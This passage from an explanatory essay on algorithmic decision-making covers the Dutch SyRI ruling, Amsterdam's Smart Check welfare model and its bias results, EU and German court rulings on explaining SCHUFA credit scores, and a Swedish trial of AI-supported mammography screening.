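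According to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the state described SyRI as a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies between existing records, such as two claimants who were registered at different addresses but lived together. The state refused to disclose the model or its indicators, even to the court, arguing that people might then adjust their behaviour. The court said it therefore could not assess whether the state's description was correct.

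Wisconsin's Supreme Court had faced similar secrecy over COMPAS and left it to Loomis to show that the score was unreliable, but the Hague court put the burden on the state. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a government that intrudes on private life must show that the intrusion is necessary and proportionate, so anything the judges could not check weakened the government's case. They could not check how the indicators had been validated, and they found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. An analyst screened out false alarms, but the court thought this insufficient because the final selection was also secret.

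The court also could not rule out discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 benefit claimants, and 30 in each have broken the rules. If inspectors check only the first district, they will find 30 offenders there and none in the second, so they will seem to have chosen the right place. The law let officials adjust the model using the results of earlier investigations, so this kind of bias could have fed back into the scores.

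The judgment was narrower than opponents of profiling might have wished. The court accepted that benefit fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, and it did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked. It objected to the lack of transparency, the very wide range of data that officials could use, and the absence of an independent review before each project. It also left room for secrecy if other legal safeguards made up for it. A new law that had independent inspectors examine the model might therefore pass the same test.

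### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes when it began designing Smart Check in 2019, a model to select new welfare applications for closer review. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model and data on its results. The Pulitzer Center carries their main article, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports published the statistical analysis.

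Until 2007 the city had visited every applicant at home. Since then, caseworkers had referred suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped that a model would flag fewer people and be right more often. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

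Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", the sort of interpretable model that Rudin wanted courts to use. Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so an official can see which facts raised a score and by how much. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

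The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up any prejudice in the caseworkers' choices. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

The city consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, among others, and they approved the plan. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard of the plan in autumn 2021 and opposed it. Its criticism persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council called on the city to stop the experiment because it touched people's fundamental rights. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everybody was disproportionate, but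 the city went ahead.

### Testing for bias

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

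The model was unfair to foreigners by the first three measures and to Dutch citizens by the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure, reasoning that each group should bear the same burden of needless investigations.

This choice is debatable. The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share in the second row to 13.7%, it would have met its own standard. But it would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants.

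Choosing another measure would only have moved the problem. Suppose the model flags 60% of the people who warrant investigation and 30% of those who do not, whatever their nationality. Among 100 Dutch applicants, 47 of whom warrant investigation, it makes about 28 correct flags and 16 wrong ones, so 36% of its flags are wrong. Among 100 non-Dutch applicants, 60 of whom warrant investigation, it makes 36 correct flags and 12 wrong ones, so 25% are wrong. An imperfect model cannot equalise all these measures when the groups differ in how often they warrant investigation. (That difference may itself partly reflect how caseworkers judged past cases.)

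The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. It gave less weight to cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had warranted investigation and more weight to cases in which they had not. It did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared. But the city made no correction for other groups, and parents, whom the model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared relatively worse than before. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could also hide unfairness to migrant women.

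### The live pilot and why the city stopped

Between June and August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than foreigners to be wrongly flagged.

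The main article says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers. If so, the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier work.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because it had learned from cases in which more than half the people warranted investigation. This made the threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played some part, since 1,600 applications is a small sample. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, the gap would be about 22%. A model equally likely to wrongly flag men and women would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. If the model made more wrong flags than this with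 the same percentage gap, chance would be a less likely explanation.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found such a biased result very hard to justify. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

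Openness made Smart Check's failure easy to find, although it did not make the system accurate. The city could measure the bias in three months and stop, whereas the tax service had used nationality for years before outsiders could confirm it.

### Whether the state may sort people by suspicion at all

De Zwart would have objected even if the pilot had gone perfectly. He told the journalists that Amsterdam had used every tool of responsible AI on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea", because past data cannot show what a particular citizen will do. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a book on fairness, argues that people should settle whether an institution may use such a system before they debate its error rates. An organisation can often equalise errors between groups fairly easily, and may then present this as an answer to people who object to the whole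 practice.

Lee-Stronach similarly distinguishes what an institution may judge from how it reaches its judgment. An employer who used software to guess applicants' sexual orientation would wrong them even if the guess never affected who got the job. Publishing the formula would not help, and greater accuracy would make the intrusion worse. Welfare is a harder case, because the state is entitled to check whether a claim is correct. Critics dispute whether it may treat one applicant as more suspect than another because that applicant resembles people who made mistakes in the past.

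The case for doing so begins with the number of inspectors. Suppose 10,000 people apply for welfare, 700 of the applications have serious errors, and the city can investigate 1,000. If it picks at random, it will find about 70 of the errors and investigate 930 people for nothing. If it uses a model that is right in 40% of its flags, it will find 400 and investigate 600 people for nothing. Good targeting spares innocent people as well as saving money. (Smart Check's pilot did not deliver this benefit, but another model might.)

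Without a model, caseworkers still sort applicants, using their own judgement. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to a process that its own tests had found to be biased. The data scientist Loek Berkers, who worked on the project, said that many of de Zwart's criticisms applied equally to the caseworkers. Nobody can inspect how much weight a caseworker gives to an applicant's surname or manner, or correct it by retraining. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by 2025 had postponed it several times.

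The chapter on legitimacy replies that a model should be compared with a whole office, not with one caseworker's mind. Because officials are inscrutable and make mistakes, public bodies have procedures that oblige them to give reasons and let people challenge decisions. A model that gives no reasons removes that protection. This argument works well against the childcare model but much less well against Smart Check, which could show the basis for a flag more exactly than most caseworkers could. Procedures also protect people only if officials follow them, and the tax service often refused to give parents reasons even for decisions made by its own staff.

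A better reason to hold the state to a high standard is that a parent can't choose another tax service, whereas a borrower rejected by one bank over a credit score can try another. Benefit recipients may also have less faith in formal remedies than lawyers do. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, offering a right of appeal increased recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition.

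In a June report, Amnesty International (2026) assesses risk profiling by governments against international human rights standards, describing the Dutch system and others in countries such as Denmark and France. Amnesty says automated profiling has led to human rights violations in many cases. In its 2021 report, it called for a ban on nationality and ethnicity data in risk scores used to look for suspects, and on self-learning algorithms in public decisions that affect people's rights or have a major impact on society.

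A ban on nationality data is easy to defend after the Ghanaian searches. Whether other ways of sorting people are acceptable depends largely on what happens to those who are flagged. If an official had phoned the parent to ask for the missing signature and kept paying in the meantime, a wrong flag would have taken up a few minutes of the family's time. Instead, the tax service could withhold the money, refuse to explain and then demand years of benefits back at once. Under those conditions, even a transparent and fairly accurate model would seriously harm the innocent people it flagged.

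A welfare office that uses a model should still choose some of its checks at random. Random checks don't single anyone out as a suspect. They also show how common errors are among people whom neither the model nor the caseworkers would have picked, and without that figure the office cannot tell whether its targeting works. In the example above, making 100 of the 1,000 checks random would mean finding about 33 fewer errors.

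## European credit scores and the right to know how they are made

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment had found her finances too weak. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which carried out the assessment, had reached this result, and her case eventually went to the EU's highest court.

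CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm gave her a score and said that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting".

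That answer explains very little. Suppose age, sex and address can each earn up to 100 points, and the score is their average. A woman with 90 points for age, 90 for sex and none for her address scores 60. So does a woman with 60 points for each. Both would get the same answer, that the three factors are weighted equally, although only the first lost most of her points because of her address.

The information the firm sent CK also conflicted with the refusal. It showed that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't pay €10 a month.

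An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough, and the ruling became final. The firm sent nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcement, nevertheless decided that the firm had done its duty. CK sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what the firm had to hand over. The expert listed four things:

1. The personal data that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex.
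2. The mathematical formula.
3. The value that the firm gave CK for each factor.
4. The exact ranges within which different data receive the same value.

With these, CK could have redone the calculation herself. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and six months after hers. CK could then have checked whether the firm used the rule it described, since a false formula would be unlikely to fit everyone else's scores.

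### When a score counts as the decision

The EU court put CK's case on hold while it dealt with a German dispute about who makes the decision when a bank turns someone down over a credit bureau's score. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. The duty to explain the logic applies to these decisions, so a bureau that makes no decisions could argue that the duty does not apply to it.

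SCHUFA, the German bureau in that dispute, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. The figure comes from *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. In a conference presentation, Blasek (2025) outlines how a bank used to refuse a customer a good contract because of a poor SCHUFA score but give no information about the score. SCHUFA would offer only general remarks on how it calculated scores, arguing that it had made no automated decision itself.

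The EU court closed this gap in December 2023. According to *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, an analysis by the think tank cep, the court ruled that automatically calculating a score is already a "decision" if lending depends decisively on it in practice. The court attributed that decision to the credit bureau, which has the authority to classify, even though the bank signs the refusal.

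This matches how lenders seem to behave. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021), a German state's data protection authority, wrote that when a bureau rates a customer as only moderately creditworthy, the bank treats this as unquestionable fact and usually refuses the loan. Sometimes no employee looks at the case. In a dispute before Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order company's system could automatically refuse to let a customer pay by invoice or instalments if a bureau sent a negative report.

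### What the court said CK could demand

In February 2025 the EU court ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be short and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The firm can't refuse to explain the calculation on the grounds that it is too complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

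The firm therefore had to explain why the score it showed CK differed from the assessment that led to the refusal, but it did not have to send her everything on the expert's list. For most people this is the better rule, because CK mainly needs to know why she was refused the phone contract, which is hard to learn from a page of algebra.

The rule is less useful for catching a false explanation. The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, but CK cannot tell whether she has received one. She noticed the problem with "equal weighting" because the phone company had treated her as a bad risk. If the firm had blamed her address when the real cause was her age, the explanation would have been consistent with the refusal, and she would have had no reason to doubt it.

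The court left such checks to bodies with legal powers. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at risk, and the court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. The judges in *Loomis*, by contrast, had accepted a secret formula and relied on written warnings. But under the European ruling, a company has to hand over the material only when it claims protection for it. A company that instead sends a simple, false explanation may never be checked unless the customer complains and the authority uses its power to demand the records.

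### Proving that the score mattered

The 2023 ruling covers a credit score only if the lender's decision depends decisively on it. Rejected customers can't see how the bank decided, yet several German appeal courts expected them to show that the score was decisive. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), OLG München saw no basis for an order against automated scoring because the claimant had not set out a decision that rested mainly on the score.

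On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four cases on this question. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. SCHUFA had sent a man a letter with a table of all the scores it had passed to companies over the previous year. For each score it gave a probability that he would meet his obligations, and it rated types of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–". The probability ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank, and the letter did not explain why.

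The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to state the weight of the most influential criteria, whether or not any score had harmed the man. The Federal Court overturned that order and sent all four cases back to Dresden. It agreed that calculating the score was an automated decision, but held that a person has a right to the explanation only if a company relied decisively on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

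The man still has to prove that this happened, but the court made that much easier. He must show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and that this company or an affiliated one made a decision against him around the same time. The court will then presume that the decision rested mainly on the score, and SCHUFA has to show otherwise. Pfitzer lists six appeal courts, including Munich's, whose stricter standards the Federal Court rejected. SCHUFA's side had also pointed out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the court replied that this duty does not show how much banks rely on the score in practice.

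A Bavarian case gives some idea of how reliable this presumption is. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court judgment, concerns a woman who was repeatedly refused consumer loans of around €2,500 to €3,000. A borrower can try another bank, but that bank may well consult the same bureau. The judgment lists 19 occasions in ten months on which SCHUFA sent companies one or more scores for her. Some of the companies refused her without giving a reason, and some cited her poor score.

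SCHUFA argued that it makes no decisions and that its contracts forbid customers from processing the score automatically. The Bayreuth judge thought it would be highly unusual for a company handling small loans in bulk to review a refusal individually after a bad report. He also said SCHUFA could easily have asked its customers why they had refused her.

But the woman's main bank had also refused her credit, and SCHUFA had sent the bank no score when the bank enquired in July 2023. Lenders evidently refuse credit for other reasons too, so the presumption will sometimes be wrong. It is most likely to be wrong when the score was good. The Bayreuth judge relied on appearances "at least" for bad scores, but the Federal Court's test, as Pfitzer reports it, does not mention whether the score was good or bad. A bureau could presumably use a good score to rebut the presumption.

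If the presumption is wrong, it does little harm, because SCHUFA just has to explain a score that made no difference. Without the presumption, people who were refused a loan because of their scores would often be unable to prove it. Unlike the presumption that hurt the Horizon defendants, this one puts the burden of proof on the party that can get the evidence.

### Why a blanket plea of secrecy fails

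The court found SCHUFA's letter inadequate for a score that did determine an outcome. SCHUFA must explain what criteria it uses to rate each type of data and how it weighs the types against each other. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as why it gave one bank very different probabilities.

SCHUFA objected that this would reveal its method. German courts had long accepted that argument, relying on a 2014 Federal Court ruling that treated the weights as a trade secret. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the court has now rejected the general claim that explaining the weights would expose a protected algorithm. Because SCHUFA does not have to disclose the formula, it must explain specifically what would be revealed and how. A court or authority must weigh even a genuine trade secret against the customer's interest.

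The judgments also limit the right in two ways. The man's letter included a "basic score" of 20.22%, which SCHUFA says it calculates only to inform the person and never sends to companies. If Dresden finds this is true, SCHUFA does not have to explain that score. The court also saw no right under the GDPR to an explanation of how much a lender can learn from a score, or to information about a scoring model's scientific soundness.

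Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), welcomes the presumption but objects that people can examine the calculation only after they have failed to get a loan or a flat. Hubrig argues that a right that should let citizens question the systems that govern their lives has become a tool for limiting damage. The judgments will still matter long after SCHUFA's old formula has gone, Hubrig adds, because they interpret the GDPR for algorithmic assessments in general.

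The criticism is fair, and the rule may harm people beyond a single refusal. SCHUFA used data on the past year's credit activity, including applications for credit cards, so someone who suspects a problem and applies for credit to find out may make their score worse. But millions of people have scores that never affect them, and requiring a bureau to write each of them an individual explanation on request would be expensive. A bureau could avoid most of that cost by publishing a general account of its weights once, which would also help people before they apply.

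### The score without each item

In April 2025 the Bayreuth judge followed the EU court's suggestion to explain a score by showing how changes in the data would affect it. The judge ordered SCHUFA to list the data it had used for each score and state what the score would have been without each item.

He thought this would be more useful to the woman than a formula, because she could see which kinds of behaviour to avoid. A formula would mainly interest people who wanted to copy SCHUFA's method, and he did not think they could rebuild it from these figures. That is doubtful for a simple score in which each item adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. Leaving out an item reveals its points, so people who pooled their letters could reconstruct much of the table. He also argued, more convincingly, that SCHUFA's market position probably depends less on its software than on the many companies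 that regularly supply it with data.

Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations does not apply to these figures because they would come from SCHUFA's own model, but a list of correct figures can still mislead people.

A hypothetical score starts at 95 and drops to 60 if the file contains any record of a serious default. A man's file has two such records, for an unpaid phone bill and an unpaid gas bill.

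| Data left out | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60 |
| Phone bill | 60 |
| Gas bill | 60 |
| Both bills | 95 |

The phone bill and the gas bill together lowered the man's score by 35 points. But if SCHUFA leaves out one item at a time, each bill appears to have made no difference, and he might conclude that something else is wrong with his file.

The judge seems to have foreseen this. His order requires SCHUFA to group similar items that each change nothing on their own, and to state what the score would be without the whole group. Two unpaid bills are similar items, so the man would also see the last line of the table.

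The rule does not help if the items are different in kind. Suppose the man has one unpaid bill and has moved house four times in two years, and either is enough to lower his score to 60. Leaving out the bill changes nothing, because the moves keep the score at 60. Leaving out all the moves, which form their own group, changes nothing either, because of the bill. SCHUFA would have obeyed the order, but the man would still not know why his score was low.

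It also fails if each item has a small effect on its own. Suppose the score is 60 with both bills, 62 if either one is removed and 95 if both are. Each bill seems to lower the score by two points. Since each one changes the score, the order does not require SCHUFA to group them, and the man never learns that together they lower it by another 31 points.

SCHUFA could not practically report every combination. There are 4,095 ways to leave out one or more of 12 items, and more than a million for 20 items. Under the order, SCHUFA largely chooses which combinations to show, because the judge did not define "similar".

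A court could instead ask the bureau for the smallest set of items whose removal would have raised the person to the next rating level. A computer would search the combinations, and the man with one bill and four moves would get a single sentence naming both causes. If several sets were equally small, the bureau should have to list them all, so it could not pick the least embarrassing one.

A credit bureau can calculate a score without an unpaid bill by removing the record, but it has no obvious way to leave out the length of a credit history, because everyone's history has some length. It must substitute something else, such as an average history or none at all. A woman's five-year history would seem to lower her score compared with a ten-year average, but raise it compared with no history. The EU court's wording avoids this difficulty because it refers to a variation in the data, and a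 statement such as "With a history of ten years, your score would have been 80" has only one meaning.

The judge also awarded the woman €3,000 for the powerlessness she felt at not knowing which data counted against her or how to behave. She had told the court that the refusals made her feel like a leper. He accepted that the banks might have turned her down even if SCHUFA had followed every rule, so the payment compensated her for the lack of information and not for the lost loans.

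He also considered the score a statement of fact, which can be wrong, whereas earlier Federal Court rulings had treated it as an opinion. He wrote that computer programs have no freedom of expression, and SCHUFA itself described the score as the product of a scientifically established method.

A credit score is hard to prove wrong. According to the judgment, a score of 80% means that the person belongs to a group whose members collectively meet 80% of their obligations. One customer's record does not refute that, whether the customer has never missed a payment or defaults the next day. Only the payment records of the whole group could show that the figure was wrong, and the bureau holds those.

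### A score that people can add up

In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score that uses twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999 points. According to Blasek, the old system used more than 250 criteria to produce six scores for different industries. SCHUFA says on its website that each criterion earns points that anyone can add together, that banks, shops and phone companies all use the same score, and that customers now see the same number as the companies. It calls the new score "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks".

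A made-up example of a 22-year-old woman who has no credit card and moved house last year shows what adding points achieves. It uses three criteria that consumers have mentioned in complaints, but the numbers are invented.

| Criterion | Her points | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 | 100 |
| Age of current address | 20 | 80 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 90 | 120 |
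| Total | 110 | 300 |

She can see that she is missing 190 points: 100 for the card, 60 for the move and 30 for the enquiries. Staying at her address until it earns full points will add 60 points to her total, whatever happens to the other criteria. In a score like this, no criterion can hide the effect of another, so the problem of the unpaid bill and the four moves can't arise between criteria.

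The problem can still arise within a criterion. If three or more enquiries earned no points and she had five, leaving out any one would not change her points. But the enquiries are similar, so the Bayreuth rule would deal with them.

If all companies really do receive the same number, the new score also prevents the kind of discrepancy seen in the man's letter, where one bank's enquiries had produced probabilities from 2% to 22%. It is an interpretable model of the kind Rudin recommends, and like Amsterdam's Smart Check it shows how much each fact counts. SCHUFA had fought for years to keep its weights secret, and its decision to show people their points suggests that it needed the secrecy less than it had claimed.

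### The dispute moves to the criteria

In June 2026 vzbv published an analysis of complaints that German consumer advice centres had received between March and May. The complaints show what kinds of objection consumers still raise to scores of this sort, but vzbv notes that they do not show how common any problem is, because the centres had picked out striking cases.

Some people could not get an answer about their own case. One man asked specific questions about his calculation and received a general description. Another wrote to SCHUFA in early April asking for information and a correction, and had heard nothing by 3 May. A third found that SCHUFA had the wrong date for his move. SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and did not tell him where it got the date. A score that is easy to add up can still be wrong if one of its entries is, so these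 complaints contradict the claim of complete transparency fairly directly.

Others understood the score but thought it unreasonable. They had lost points for changing banks to avoid fees, switching to a cheaper provider, moving house or never having needed a credit card. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one of them asked. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated ordinary features of being young as signs of risk. Another complaint suggests that full points require a credit card more than 15 years old. If so, someone who got their first card at 18 cannot earn full points before the age of 33.

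SCHUFA told the Bayreuth court that people who move often are more likely to default or to be out of their creditors' reach, and the woman did not dispute this. That correlation gives lenders a legitimate reason to consider how often someone moves. But nobody outside SCHUFA can tell from the points how strong the correlation is, or whether it persists among people who are alike in other ways. Young people move more often and have shorter credit histories, so the score may in effect count their youth several times. A well-built model would allow for that, but the points table alone does not show whether SCHUFA's does.

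The Federal Court held that the GDPR gives no right to information about a model's scientific soundness. The Dresden court had wanted SCHUFA to explain how much the man's score could tell a lender. The Bayreuth judge had refused a similar request more bluntly, writing that "a probability value is a probability value" and that it was for SCHUFA's customers to decide how much weight to give it. As the calculation becomes public, people who want to challenge it most need to know how scientifically sound it is.

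At little cost, SCHUFA could publish the share of people who later failed to pay for each range of points and each criterion, much as Bamboo Health published overdose deaths by score for NarxCare. The German government accepts weaker evidence. Asked whether private bureaus are a suitable way to judge people's ability to pay, it points in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) to the demand for their services as a sign that companies consider them suitable. Demand shows that lenders find scores useful, but not that any particular criterion is fair or accurate, since a lender loses little by turning away a reliable customer and may never learn of the mistake.

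One complaint in vzbv's report came from a man with more than €300,000 in available money and no debts, whose new score was 695. SCHUFA calculates scores from the information it has stored. Rijo's list of data types, taken from the judgments on the old scores, includes debts, defaults and credit history but not savings. The man's own bank can see his money. Under Lange's total evidence view, the bank should overrule the score because it has a strong reason that the score did not take into account. A phone company that sees only the 695 has no such reason, so he would have to persuade it by other means.

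Openness has also begun to change how people behave. Some told the advice centres that they now felt forced to choose contracts with the score in mind. The Bayreuth judge had wanted people to be able to avoid whatever lowered their scores, and they are now doing so. But a customer who keeps a bank account only to protect its age, when a rival's costs €10 a month less, pays an extra €120 a year for points without becoming a more reliable borrower. If many people do the same, the age of an account will predict reliability less well than it did when nobody knew it counted.

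### Where the law now stands

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, took effect on 20 November 2026. A first attempt to pass it lapsed with the previous parliament, and the Bundestag adopted the present version on 17 April 2026. The government says the provision sets detailed rules on which categories of data a score may use and what people must be told about the score. Individuals will still enforce their rights through the GDPR, according to vzbv, so the Federal Court's presumption remains important.

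A rule about which data may be used addresses the question about the flat better than any explanation could. If a legislature thinks that moving house should not affect a person's credit, it can forbid that criterion, no matter how predictive it is. vzbv still wants to know how the law will keep facts unrelated to payment from unfairly harming people, ensure that models are valid, and help people in unusual circumstances.

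It also asks how consumers can find out how a score affected whether they got a loan or a phone contract. Consumers can't learn this from SCHUFA's table of points, because banks combine the score with other information. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses this part of the problem for certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It gives people a right to have the organisation that used the system to make a decision explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In CK's case, the phone company would have to give the explanation, not Dun & Bradstreet.

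The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and it is debatable whether a score that people can add up by hand is an AI system. But the article calls for an explanation of the score's role in the decision. In GDPR cases, this has had to be established through presumptions. A bank knows whether it refused a customer because of the score, so an honest answer would spare the customer from having to prove it.

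## Medical image reading and when doctors should defer to AI

A program that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used for breast screening, is easier to test than a credit score, which a rejected customer can hardly prove wrong. Biopsies and later diagnoses show which women had cancer. Swedish researchers tested such a program on about 106,000 women. Their study is the best evidence so far for relying on a medical system whose reasoning doctors cannot follow.

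### The Swedish mammography trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned each woman to one of two kinds of screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious findings on the image, according to Lund University.

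*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same trial. Sánchez (2026) summarises that analysis in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
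| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that was diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared. AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

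Interval cancers fell by 12%, but the fall was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided beforehand to count a rise of up to 20% as no worse than the usual screening, so the result only just passed.

Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity with AI would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or about 78%. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

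At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it also doesn't show that AI can replace radiologists. The screening programme deferred to the AI only on whether a mammogram needed a second reader. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023) suggests how many cancers this could miss. Of 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, an AI system with the same ten-point scale scored 69 below 10. In 21 of those 69 cases, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer. A single reader would have missed perhaps half of the 21, or about 1% of the 949. In Sweden, the extra cancers that AI helped to find clearly outweighed losses of this size.

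In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The radiologists were fairly experienced, and there were no data on ethnicity. Results from Britain suggest that the benefit is not limited to Sweden. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (Pickover, 2026) reports that AI could raise detection in Britain by 10.4%.

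### Reliance without understanding

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a view called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Nobody has to follow the calculation. A doctor could trust a program's dose for chemotherapy, for example, because the program has proved reliable in four ways:

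1. Its makers have compared its answers with known solutions and experimental data.
2. Its results reflect real features of the problem and not quirks of the model.
3. Earlier uses of it, and of similar methods, have a known record of success and failure.
4. Experts in the field have judged and approved it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that a second program cannot solve the problem of opacity by explaining the first. Suppose one program diagnoses skin cancer and another draws a heat map of the features behind the diagnosis. The doctor needs a reason to think that the heat map is right, and the program that drew it may be just as opaque. Rudin criticizes post-hoc explanations on similar grounds. But the argument does not apply to the interpretable models she prefers, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma answer that insisting on such models may defeat the purpose of using AI. Their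 answer is stronger for medical images than for criminal records, since Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to achieve with images.

The philosopher Alex John London has defended opaque AI by comparing it to treatments that medicine already relies on although nobody fully understands why they work, such as lithium for mood disorders. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies that doctors give less effective and less respectful care if they cannot explain their decisions to patients. Chan would allow black boxes only for patients in dire situations, or where the doctor can confirm the result independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker.

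The spellchecker rule suits the marks on a mammogram, because a radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge it, but it doesn't suit a low score, which doesn't point to any spot. Chan's rule would therefore seem to forbid dropping the second reader, even though a large trial found that the whole arrangement worked. For a decision like that, the trial is a better guide than any justification the program could produce.

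The comparison with lithium has a different weakness, because software changes and lithium does not. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Another update might not improve performance, so a hospital cannot assume that evidence for one version applies to the next.

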